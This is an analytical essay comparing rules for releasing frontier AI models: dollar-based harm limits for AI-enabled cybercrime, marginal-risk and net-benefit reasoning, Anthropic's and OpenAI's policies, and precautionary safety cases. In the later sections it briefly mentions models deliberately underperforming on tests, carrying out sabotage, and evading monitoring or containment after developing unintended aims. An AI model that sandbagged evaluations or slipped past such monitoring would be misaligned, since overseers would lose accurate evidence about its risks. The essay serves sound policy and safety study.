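| Public service | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion | No |
| Public service with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion | No |
| Vetted users | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion | Yes |
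| Internal deployment | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Yes |

To stay under a benchmark of $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 divided by 67.9). A $500 million benchmark would require a cut to about 0.7%. Vetted access passes in the table because Anterola and colleagues assume it removes 99.9% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 91% of the harm from the most capable states. They present 1.5% as a target for auditors to check and do not claim any existing vetting scheme achieves it.

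### Assumptions behind the dollar figures

Only the $500 billion baseline and the simulated break-in come from outside evidence. Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors, the number of extra attempts and most of the success rates, and they fitted the ten types of attack so that the total would come to $500 billion. They acknowledge this and say that nobody should use the figures for release decisions without independent validation. The result for vetted users is especially sensitive to these assumptions. If vetting let through 2% of the harm from the two least skilled groups of attackers, instead of the assumed 0.1% and 0.5%, the total would be about $1.2 billion and vetted access would fail.

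Most of the harm in the calculation, $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion, comes from ordinary crime such as phishing, payment fraud, simple malware and ransomware against small firms. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated break-in would still add about $49.9 billion, so a $1 billion limit would have ruled out public access to much weaker models as well. Either public AI services were already doing enormous damage, the limit is too low, or the assumed gains for petty criminals are too high. Nobody measured those gains, so the calculation can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

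The total also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If defenders' use of AI prevented 75% of the added harm from ordinary crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. But other choices make the estimate too low. For example, it applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts, which assumes that established criminals would not use the model to improve. If their 50,000 ransomware attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, that one type of attack would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

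The $1 billion benchmark comes from California's SB 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a total for a whole year. About $19.2 billion of that total comes from 1.9 million separate account thefts at $10,000 each. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the benchmark only as an order of magnitude. But they give no argument that society should tolerate $1 billion a year in damage from one model, and the 1.5% target depends on that figure. With a limit of $10 billion, exposure could be about 15% of public access.

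They do not propose the dollar total as a rule for releases either. They suggest strengthening safeguards once a model can reliably complete the whole simulated break-in, and they would keep this capability threshold even if the dollar figures changed. Koessler and colleagues likewise recommend using risk estimates to support capability thresholds, though here the estimate served more to explain why the threshold matters than to set it.

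### No comparable figure for biology or AI research

The same formula gives no usable number for biological weapons. For cybercrime, records of past attacks give at least a rough idea of all three terms. Effectively nobody has attempted a sophisticated biological attack in modern times, nobody has observed the full chain of steps succeeding, and the number of deaths per success is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each term, but Anterola and colleagues point out that there is no record of outcomes to check those estimates against.

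One way to estimate the chance that a biological attack succeeds is to divide it into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. AI helps most with the early stages, where the obstacle is a lack of information. Suppose that it raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 30% to 90%, and that the chance of completing all the later stages is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance triples, but only from 3 to 9 in 100,000. How much that matters depends on how many attacks are attempted and how many people a successful one would kill, and nobody knows either number. The later stages may also be easier than this calculation assumes, because an attacker who cannot obtain a pathogen in one way may try another.

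To set a threshold, Anterola and colleagues would need a test that covers the whole chain, that several companies accept, and that the best models have not already mastered, but they found none. They also lacked expert estimates of how much AI helps with the stages that depend on laboratory skill and physical materials.

Automated AI research was even harder to fit into the formula because it does not lead to one particular kind of harm. It could speed up the arrival of dangerous capabilities and make new models harder to understand and control. Its threshold is therefore based on the rate of AI progress, and is reached when progress runs at five times its earlier trend for at least three months.

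They derived it by reconciling two companies' rules. OpenAI's Critical level refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's threshold refers to progress at twice the rate over a year. If "several" means three, both rules describe 12 months of extra progress, since the first fits 15 months of progress into three and the second fits 24 months into 12. On a combined index of benchmark scores, Claude Mythos Preview showed progress at about 2.7 times Anthropic's earlier trend, so it did not cross the line.

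Anterola and colleagues measure cyber risk in dollars and the pace of AI research in multiples of a trend, and they would measure biological risk in deaths. They could convert deaths into dollars with an official value for a statistical life, but there is no such conversion for a rate of progress. They consider loss of control only as something that faster research might make worse. The summed-harm rule needs a total across all serious risks, but their calculation produces a total only for cybercrime.

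### Whether the precision is invented

Critics can fairly say that such numbers make guesses look like measurements. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and explain why methods from nuclear safety transfer poorly. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and give each a probability. This is harder for a general-purpose model, because it works in open-ended settings and its errors can be hard to notice. The cyber calculation, for example, takes its 60% success rate for attacks on large companies from the simulated break-in, but Anterola and colleagues got 8.4% when they multiplied estimates for each step of such an attack.

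A company that wants to release its model can also exploit the uncertainty by choosing favourable inputs. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. A company could also ask different experts about different steps of an attack, so that no single expert determines the result.

One reply is that a company that sets no numerical limit still accepts some level of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point when grading Google DeepMind, and recommends stating the maximum acceptable risk for each domain as a probability and a severity. HSE, the British safety regulator, met similar doubts over nuclear power. It acknowledged that many experts thought such risks too uncertain to quantify, but maintained that the public should have an accurate account of them.

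A rough number can also be good enough for some decisions. The FAA states its launch limit to one significant figure because the calculations are uncertain, so a launch with a calculated risk of 149 in a million still meets a limit of 100 in a million. In the cyber calculation, the expected harm from public access exceeds $1 billion even with the lowest baseline and even if 8.4% replaces 60%. For vetted access, a modest change in one untested assumption reverses the result. A developer could reasonably use the estimate as evidence against public release, but would find it much harder to defend as evidence that vetted release is safe.

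### When one remote catastrophe decides the total

A very large harm can dominate the sum even if it is extremely unlikely. Suppose someone puts the yearly chance that a model causes human extinction at one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, 80 times the limit of 100 in the earlier example, so the model exceeds the limit whatever else is true of it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion gets 8 expected deaths and might approve the release. No available test could show which estimate is right.

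A supporter of the rule can answer that extinction should dominate the total because it would be that much worse than other harms. This position is consistent, but it makes the decision depend on the least reliable number in the calculation.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, describes a version of this problem in which even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity appear infinite. It offers ALARP as a partial remedy. If the harm were infinite, ALARP would not help, because no safety measure could be disproportionately expensive. If the harm is finite, it helps somewhat. At HSE's value for a life, halving the one-in-a-million risk would be worth £6.6 billion a year, and halving the one-in-a-billion risk £6.6 million. The two people still disagree by a factor of 1,000, but they now disagree about how much to spend on safeguards,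 and they could compromise on that more easily than on whether to release the system at all.

Adding up expected harm can also make a severe event look unimportant. In the cyber calculation, attacks on critical infrastructure cost $3 billion each but add only about $0.01 billion to the total, because so few would succeed. One such attack counts as much as 300,000 account thefts, though many people would consider a long power cut worse. British guidance is mixed. HSE came to prefer expected deaths after research questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, but HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect large numbers of people dying at once. A regulator who agrees with that advice could draw a steeper line, as the Dutch do, and give up the claim that only the total matters.

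### Harms without an agreed price

Discrimination fits badly into a total measured in deaths or dollars. Suppose a hiring model unfairly rejects 50,000 disabled applicants, who lose an average of $4,000 each in wages. Their losses come to $200 million, well within a limit of $1 billion. The developer could even offset this harm by tightening its cyber safeguards. Measuring the harm in lost wages also makes a rejection count for less if the job was badly paid, and it ignores the insult of unfair treatment.

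Regulators do put prices on things that seem priceless, as HSE does with a human life, and a harm with no price may be left out of the sum. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with harms that are easier to measure, such as deaths, but warn against neglecting discrimination just because it is harder to measure. They want companies and regulators to develop suitable measures for it.

A better measure would not make discrimination interchangeable with other harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that risk managers can put risks on comparable scales without reducing them to a single value, and warns that a simplified score may end discussion too early. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) keeps different harms on separate scales and divides each into reversible and irreversible parts. In its model, checking an AI agent's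 actions or undoing them afterwards cannot replace preventing irreversible harm. A single total hides the difference between reversible and irreversible harm unless the developer accounts for it when assigning a value to each harm.

Safety regulators in other industries often limit the risk to individuals as well as the total risk. The FAA has its one-in-a-million cap, and American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, tells inspectors to look for an overall balance of safety but also includes the principle that no individual may bear an unacceptable risk. An AI regulator could limit total expected harm and also cap the harm that any one group may suffer. But each cap would be a separate limit, so the regulator would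 again have to decide which harms to cap.

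## The view that benefits and rivals' systems should count

A limit on harm leaves out what people lose when a useful system stays unavailable. Under the net-benefit rule, the developer estimates the benefits, B, and the harms, H, of each form of access, and chooses the option a for which

B(a) − H(a)

is largest. Withholding the system is one of the options.

Many people who hold this view also want the developer to count only marginal harm:

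marginal harm = harm if the system comes out − harm if it does not.

Suppose criminals would use a new model in attacks that cost $400 million a year. If they would otherwise have used a rival's model and done $370 million of damage, the marginal harm is $30 million. The developer has to treat benefits the same way. If the new model would save hospitals $100 million, but the rival's model would have saved them $90 million anyway, the marginal benefit is $10 million and the release makes the world $20 million worse off. A company that subtracted the effect of the rival's model from the harms but not from the benefits would instead report a gain of $70 million.

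### The costs of withholding

If a model would bring forward by six months a drug that saves 10,000 people a year, withholding the model for that long means about 5,000 people die whom the drug would have saved. Their deaths are easy to ignore because nobody will ever know who they were. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), expects great gains in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, and adds that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against badly built ones. The essay makes this case in general terms, though, and a developer needs figures to weigh benefits against harms.

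The other argument concerns competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

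Suppose a careful developer's rivals together create a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe. Staying in the race would add 0.2 percentage points, but the developer's research and example would lead its rivals to reduce their share to 1.7%. The total would be 1.9%, so leaving would make the world less safe. If its influence reduced the rivals' share only to 1.9%, the total would be 2.1% and the developer should leave.

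Nobody has measured this influence. Amodei believes it is strong, and says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies take more interest in the practice. But he concedes that a company at the front of the field accelerates the field, which could raise the risk from rivals' systems. He regards a halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, and prefers legislation that would slow every leading developer at once.

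### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", which were stricter for more capable models, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could train stronger models faster than it could protect them. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

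| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduces safety levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Ties required safeguards to capability thresholds; replaces fixed tests with a reasoned case that a model is far from a threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold for state programmes; drops the promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
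| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires the third level of security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; separates company plans from recommendations for the industry; introduces Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic may still pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
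| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research; limits full Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version had a broader exception. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press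 the American government to act. So Anthropic had accepted marginal-risk reasoning by 2024, although only as an exception.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for making this reasoning more central. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the higher requirements were impossible for any company to meet alone. RAND, an American research organisation, had described its top standard for protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

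Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have meant expensive safeguards or even a pause. This incentive is a serious defect in any rule that relies on the developer to report its own breaches, including the separate-limits rule.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

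For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do, and separately lists those it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep existing filters, access controls and security at least as strong | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
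| Replaces the rare experts needed to create new weapons of these kinds | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with protection against state-backed theft |
| Could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
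| Automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Record and analyse all critical development work; test models' alignment; research stronger security; publish externally reviewed reports | Make strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious employees and the models themselves |

The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations widens as models become more capable. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for known weapons. For automated research, its plan mainly lists actions such as keeping logs and running tests, while its recommendation covers what a developer should be able to demonstrate. A company could carry out the whole plan and still be unable to argue that its model was safe.

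Version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed references to cyber operations in version 3.0 without explaining why, and suggest the company may have come to see such operations as unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The policy also excludes discrimination, because Anthropic deals with non-catastrophic harms through its usage rules and other research. So when Anthropic weighs risks against benefits under this policy, it does not count a biased hiring tool among the risks.

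### The risk-benefit determination

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its public models and on internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. For each threat, the company assesses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify the risks. This applies the net-benefit rule without a formula, a unit or a minimum margin by which benefits must exceed harms.

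The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board. When Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk because it considers the industry-wide risk high, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

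These are sensible checks on an argument that a company could easily abuse, but they have two weaknesses. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so the board and the trust may be approving a report on models that people are already using. The extra approval also gives executives a reason to conclude that the absolute risk is low, because they would then need neither the marginal argument nor the approval.

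### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic makes three further commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as long as necessary, unless it loses its lead.
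- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

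None of these commitments requires a delay when several companies are similarly advanced and at least one of them is careless. This is probably the most likely situation, and it is the one Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. It had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Under these conditions, whether Anthropic must now delay anything depends on two judgements that outsiders cannot check: how soon it expects a "highly capable" model and how far behind it believes its competitors to be.

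### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 also takes rivals' systems into account, but more narrowly. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

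Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could relax its filters, but only to a level above 60%, and only if this added little to the overall risk. It would have to stay safer than the rival, so two companies with this clause could not use it to undercut each other repeatedly. But one careless developer could still lower the standard for everyone else.

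OpenAI's clause takes rivals into account only after one has acted, and it doesn't weigh benefits. Anthropic used to take a similar approach, starting from strict safeguards and treating competition as a reason to relax them. Since version 3.0 of its policy, it has started from weaker commitments and promised stronger ones if its competitors adopt them or fall well behind. The two approaches could lead to the same safeguards, but OpenAI's clause requires it to announce when it lowers its standards. Anthropic breaks no commitment if it doesn't adopt one of its own recommendations for the industry, although its Risk Reports are supposed to describe the gap.

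### Marginal risk and open weights

Marginal risk became prominent in 2024 through a dispute over open weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that warnings about open models often lacked a proper comparison with existing tools. If a model explained how to grow a dangerous bacterium, a critic still had to show that the model was more useful than a search engine or a closed model. They proposed that researchers identify a threat, assess the existing risk and defences, and only then estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add. They found too little research to do this for most kinds of misuse. That July, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring open models for danger instead of restricting them immediately.

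The method is still sound, but the 2024 comparison provides little evidence about current models. An absence of evidence was more reassuring when models were weaker. By February 2026, Anthropic could not argue strongly that its own models posed a low biological risk, even though it could block dangerous requests and monitor its users. Someone who publishes the weights of an equally capable model cannot ensure that either safeguard stays in place.

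The marginal risk also depends on which other systems an attacker could use. A closed service that refuses nearly all requests for help with weapons is a poor substitute for an open model whose refusals anyone can remove. An open model that is only slightly more capable than the closed one may therefore still add a lot to what attackers can do. If an equally capable open model is already available, the marginal risk of a second one may be close to zero, in which case most of the marginal risk comes from the first open model at each level of capability.

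A fixed baseline prevents rivals' progress from gradually making every new model look harmless. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares what a team could do using its model with what the team could do if the best AI models were still those of 2023. OpenAI uses the tools of about 2021 as its baseline when it decides which risks to track. These baselines give a steadier measure of how much danger AI has added overall, but they don't show what would happen if the company withheld its model today.

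### Five developers and one shared risk

Small additions to a risk can accumulate across developers as well as across successive models. If society will tolerate a 1% yearly chance of some disaster and five developers each release a model that adds 0.3 percentage points, each addition is well below the limit, but together they add 1.5 points, which exceeds it.

The problem is worse when the models can replace one another. Suppose an attacker needs only one of the five models, and any one of them would raise the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points. Each developer assumes that the other four will release theirs, and correctly calculates that its own model would add no further risk. All five release, and the risk rises from zero to 1.5%. A regulator could not prevent this by lowering the limit on marginal risk, because each developer's marginal risk is already zero.

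Someone who favours the net-benefit rule might accept the higher risk as long as each release brings more benefit than harm. The total benefits will then exceed the total harm, provided the developers don't count the same benefits more than once. Suppose five developers each have a model that would do 30 units of harm. The first model released brings 100 units of benefit, but the other four mostly duplicate it and add only 20 each. Releasing one model leaves the world 70 units better off, while releasing all five leaves it only 30 better off (180 units of benefit minus 150 of harm). If every developer claims the full 100 units for its own model, all five will release.

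One solution is to divide the total among the developers. With a limit of 1%, each of the five would get 0.2 percentage points and would have to cut its model's risk by a third before release. This does not work for interchangeable models, because a single release exceeds the whole limit, so someone would have to judge the five together. Either way, someone other than the individual developer has to decide, which is why many people who accept the marginal-risk argument also want rules that bind all developers at once.

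Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited. If all five developers did this, the public would at least know that the total risk was too high, but each developer could still release its model.

### Whether the developer can be trusted to judge

Critics say that a company that weighs benefits, rivals and uncertain harms for itself can justify almost any release. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and that outsiders can only choose whether to trust Anthropic's leaders. Mowshowitz also notes a change that talk of competition can hide. The second version of the policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, but under the third, Anthropic might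 pass the threshold first.

Some critics also feel misled. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the old policy bound the company. Habryka considers that policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but objects that the company benefited from a promise it did not keep.

Mowshowitz goes a little too far in saying that no commitments remain. Anthropic is still committed to keeping its existing protections, publishing Risk Reports and obtaining the board's approval in certain cases. But he is largely right about release. Unless Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors are careful, version 3.4 sets no level of risk at which the company must withhold a model.

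Defenders reply that the old policy also depended on the company's judgement, because Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and could rewrite the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that nobody knows enough about future AI to choose binding commitments wisely. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version, and still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they came to prefer an open change to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it might have paused and fallen behind, or used the exception for rivals and had an incentive to understate its own marginal risk.

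The defenders are persuasive about the old policy's faults, but their case for the new one depends on whether outsiders can examine the company's reasoning. The record so far is mixed. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had access to a private version of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated AI research. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2, while the public report said only that the factor was less than 2.

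The public cannot fully check METR's conclusions either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means that competition, already an argument for releasing models, is now also a reason to withhold evidence about their risks.

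On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen its protections, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, which would not stop the company from using the model internally. Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period to its own significant disadvantage. Six weeks is probably too short to meet that test, but the delay is evidence against the suspicion that competition will always override safety. The complaint about trust remains, because Anthropic's leaders chose both the delay and the conditions for ending it.

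## The view that a system stays withheld until shown to be safe

Under the proof-first rule, a system stays withheld until its developer has shown that it is acceptably safe, so doubt counts against release. If p is the probability, given all the evidence, that a particular form of release would be acceptably safe, the developer may go ahead only if

p ≥ c,

where c is a demanding level of confidence such as 95%.

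A company could instead stop a release only when someone has shown that it would be dangerous. If it required the same 95% certainty, it would release any model with more than a 5% chance of being safe. The two rules lead to different decisions for every model whose chance of being safe is between 5% and 95%, which probably includes most of the models people argue about. The NIST advice that Barrett and colleagues adopt is closer to the second rule, although it doesn't specify who has to establish that a risk is unacceptable.

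The choice of rule also affects how much anyone learns about a system's risks. A company that may release its model unless someone proves it dangerous has little reason to pay for a study that might find danger. If the company has to show safety first, it has a reason to gather the information, a point that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* credits to the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri.

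The threshold c can be set by comparing the harm from a wrongful release with the harm from a wrongful delay. If the wrongful release would do 99 times as much harm, the developer should release only when p is above 99%. Someone who favours the net-benefit rule could agree with that calculation. The two views differ when nobody can estimate p or compare the harms.

### The precautionary principle

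The rule of withholding something until it is shown to be safe comes from environmental and health policy, where regulators had often ignored early warnings because the science was incomplete. By the time researchers had established that asbestos causes lung disease, for example, it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The declaration says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay but doesn't require them to act. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998.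 They held that society should take precautions even when some cause-and-effect links remain unproven, and that the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". They also wanted decision-makers to consider every alternative, including doing nothing, and to involve the people who might be harmed.

Neither text demands certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that the Wingspread version requires absolute proof of safety. The proponent has to meet some standard of evidence, and people disagree about how high it should be.

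The philosopher Stephen Gardiner came to the principle through climate change. In a survey of climate ethics, Gardiner (2004) explains why weighing costs and benefits can fail under deep uncertainty. Economists have to forecast a society that will have changed beyond recognition, and their results can depend mostly on one disputed assumption, such as the rate at which they discount future losses. At 5% a year, the loss of all Denmark's real estate in 500 years, valued at $238 billion, counts as about $6 today. Discounting matters less for AI, because the feared harms could come within a few years, but the forecasting problem applies much more.

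### Gardiner's conditions and the release of AI

In 2006 Gardiner proposed a narrower principle based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. On its own, maximin is far too cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Under maximin, the first option is better because its worst result is 6 rather than 5, even if the second is 99% likely to yield 15.

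The political philosopher John Rawls described special conditions under which maximin makes sense. Gardiner adapted them and added the requirement that the feared outcomes be realistic. Each of these conditions holds for only some AI releases.

| Gardiner's condition | Where AI release seems to meet it | Where it seems not to |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know the likelihoods, or the estimates are extremely insecure | Biological attacks, severe loss of control | Routine cybercrime and discrimination, which leave records that people can count |
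| Decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees | A short delay while people keep using existing models | A delay to a medicine that would save lives |
| The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes | Open weights for a model that might help someone start an epidemic | A service that the developer can correct before much harm occurs |
| The feared outcomes are realistic | Break-ins by AI agents, which have already happened | Human extinction, on which experts disagree sharply |

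The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. This interpretation allows the gains to be large, but it assumes an answer to one of the main questions in dispute, which is whether lives saved by a new medicine can ever justify a small risk of catastrophe.

Maximin also requires an option with an acceptable worst case. Suppose the worst outcome is −100 for release and 0 for withholding. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway, the worst outcome of withholding is also −100, and maximin no longer favours it. Gardiner's principle therefore suits a single company less well than a government, or a group of governments, that can bind every developer. For a single company, the conditions come closest to holding when it is considering open weights for a model,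 nobody can establish an upper limit on the model's biological abilities, and no similar open model exists.

Clarke (2009) finds the same trade-off in the principle generally, arguing that Gardiner's version avoids forbidding every option but applies to far fewer cases than most supporters of precaution have in mind. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single formula and argues that a few practices from navigation better match people's intuitions about caution. That seems a fair warning against treating maximin as the whole of precaution, though a regulator still needs a rule that a company can follow.

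Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases precaution on an aversion to bad outcomes rather than on unknown probabilities. Suppose releasing a system has a 95% chance of a gain worth 10 and a 5% chance of a loss worth 100, while withholding it is worth 0. The expected value of release is 4.5. In Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious person may give the better outcome less weight than its probability, for example by squaring the 95% to get about 90%. The value of release then falls to about −0.7, and the person withholds the system. On this view, caution can be reasonable even after testers have measured the risk, and the worst case gets extra weight while the other outcomes still count.

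### How a safety case is built

A developer who bears the burden of proof can try to meet it with a safety case. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including aviation and carmaking, later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A simplified safety case for giving vetted users access to a model with strong hacking skills might look like this.

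| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | 500 security firms use the model on the developer's servers for six months |
| Claim that meets the objective | The chance that this access leads to a $1 billion attack is below 1 in 1,000 |
| Argument | An attacker would have to obtain an account, escape monitoring and then succeed in the attack |
| Evidence | Trials suggest chances of 5%, 10% and 10% for these steps |
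| Doubts | The testers may be less skilled than a state's hackers |

Multiplying the three chances gives 1 in 2,000, which would support the claim if the chances were independent. But an attacker good enough to steal an account may also be good at avoiding detection. If such an attacker escapes monitoring half the time, the result is 1 in 400 and the case fails. Each piece of evidence could be accurate, so a reviewer would find this problem only by questioning the argument.

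Developers sometimes present test results without explaining why those results show that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published template in which test results directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. If a model fails 200 hacking tasks, the developer still has to argue that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the testers drew out the model's best performance, and that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

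The easiest safety argument is that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm. As models improve, developers can no longer make that argument and have to show instead that safeguards would contain a model that misbehaved, or that the model would not misbehave. Both are harder to test, so the proof-first rule becomes more demanding as systems become more capable, even if c stays the same.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* complains more broadly that AI researchers tend to treat the safety case as something to write just before release. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the test flights are only part of the evidence. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document written at the end to justify a finished product. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made the related criticism that safety cases have bad effects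 on how people think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risks from the start of development. This answers Greenblatt well in principle, but it is little help with a company that has already trained its model and wants to sell it.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

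OpenAI published guidelines on 28 September 2026 that call for the safety case earlier, during training. The company believes developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The most detailed account is Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

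Such a case is a three-part argument that the run can proceed at an acceptable risk. Training should make the model less likely to develop aims its operators did not intend. Containment should limit what the model can access if it does develop them, and monitoring should catch whatever it still attempts.

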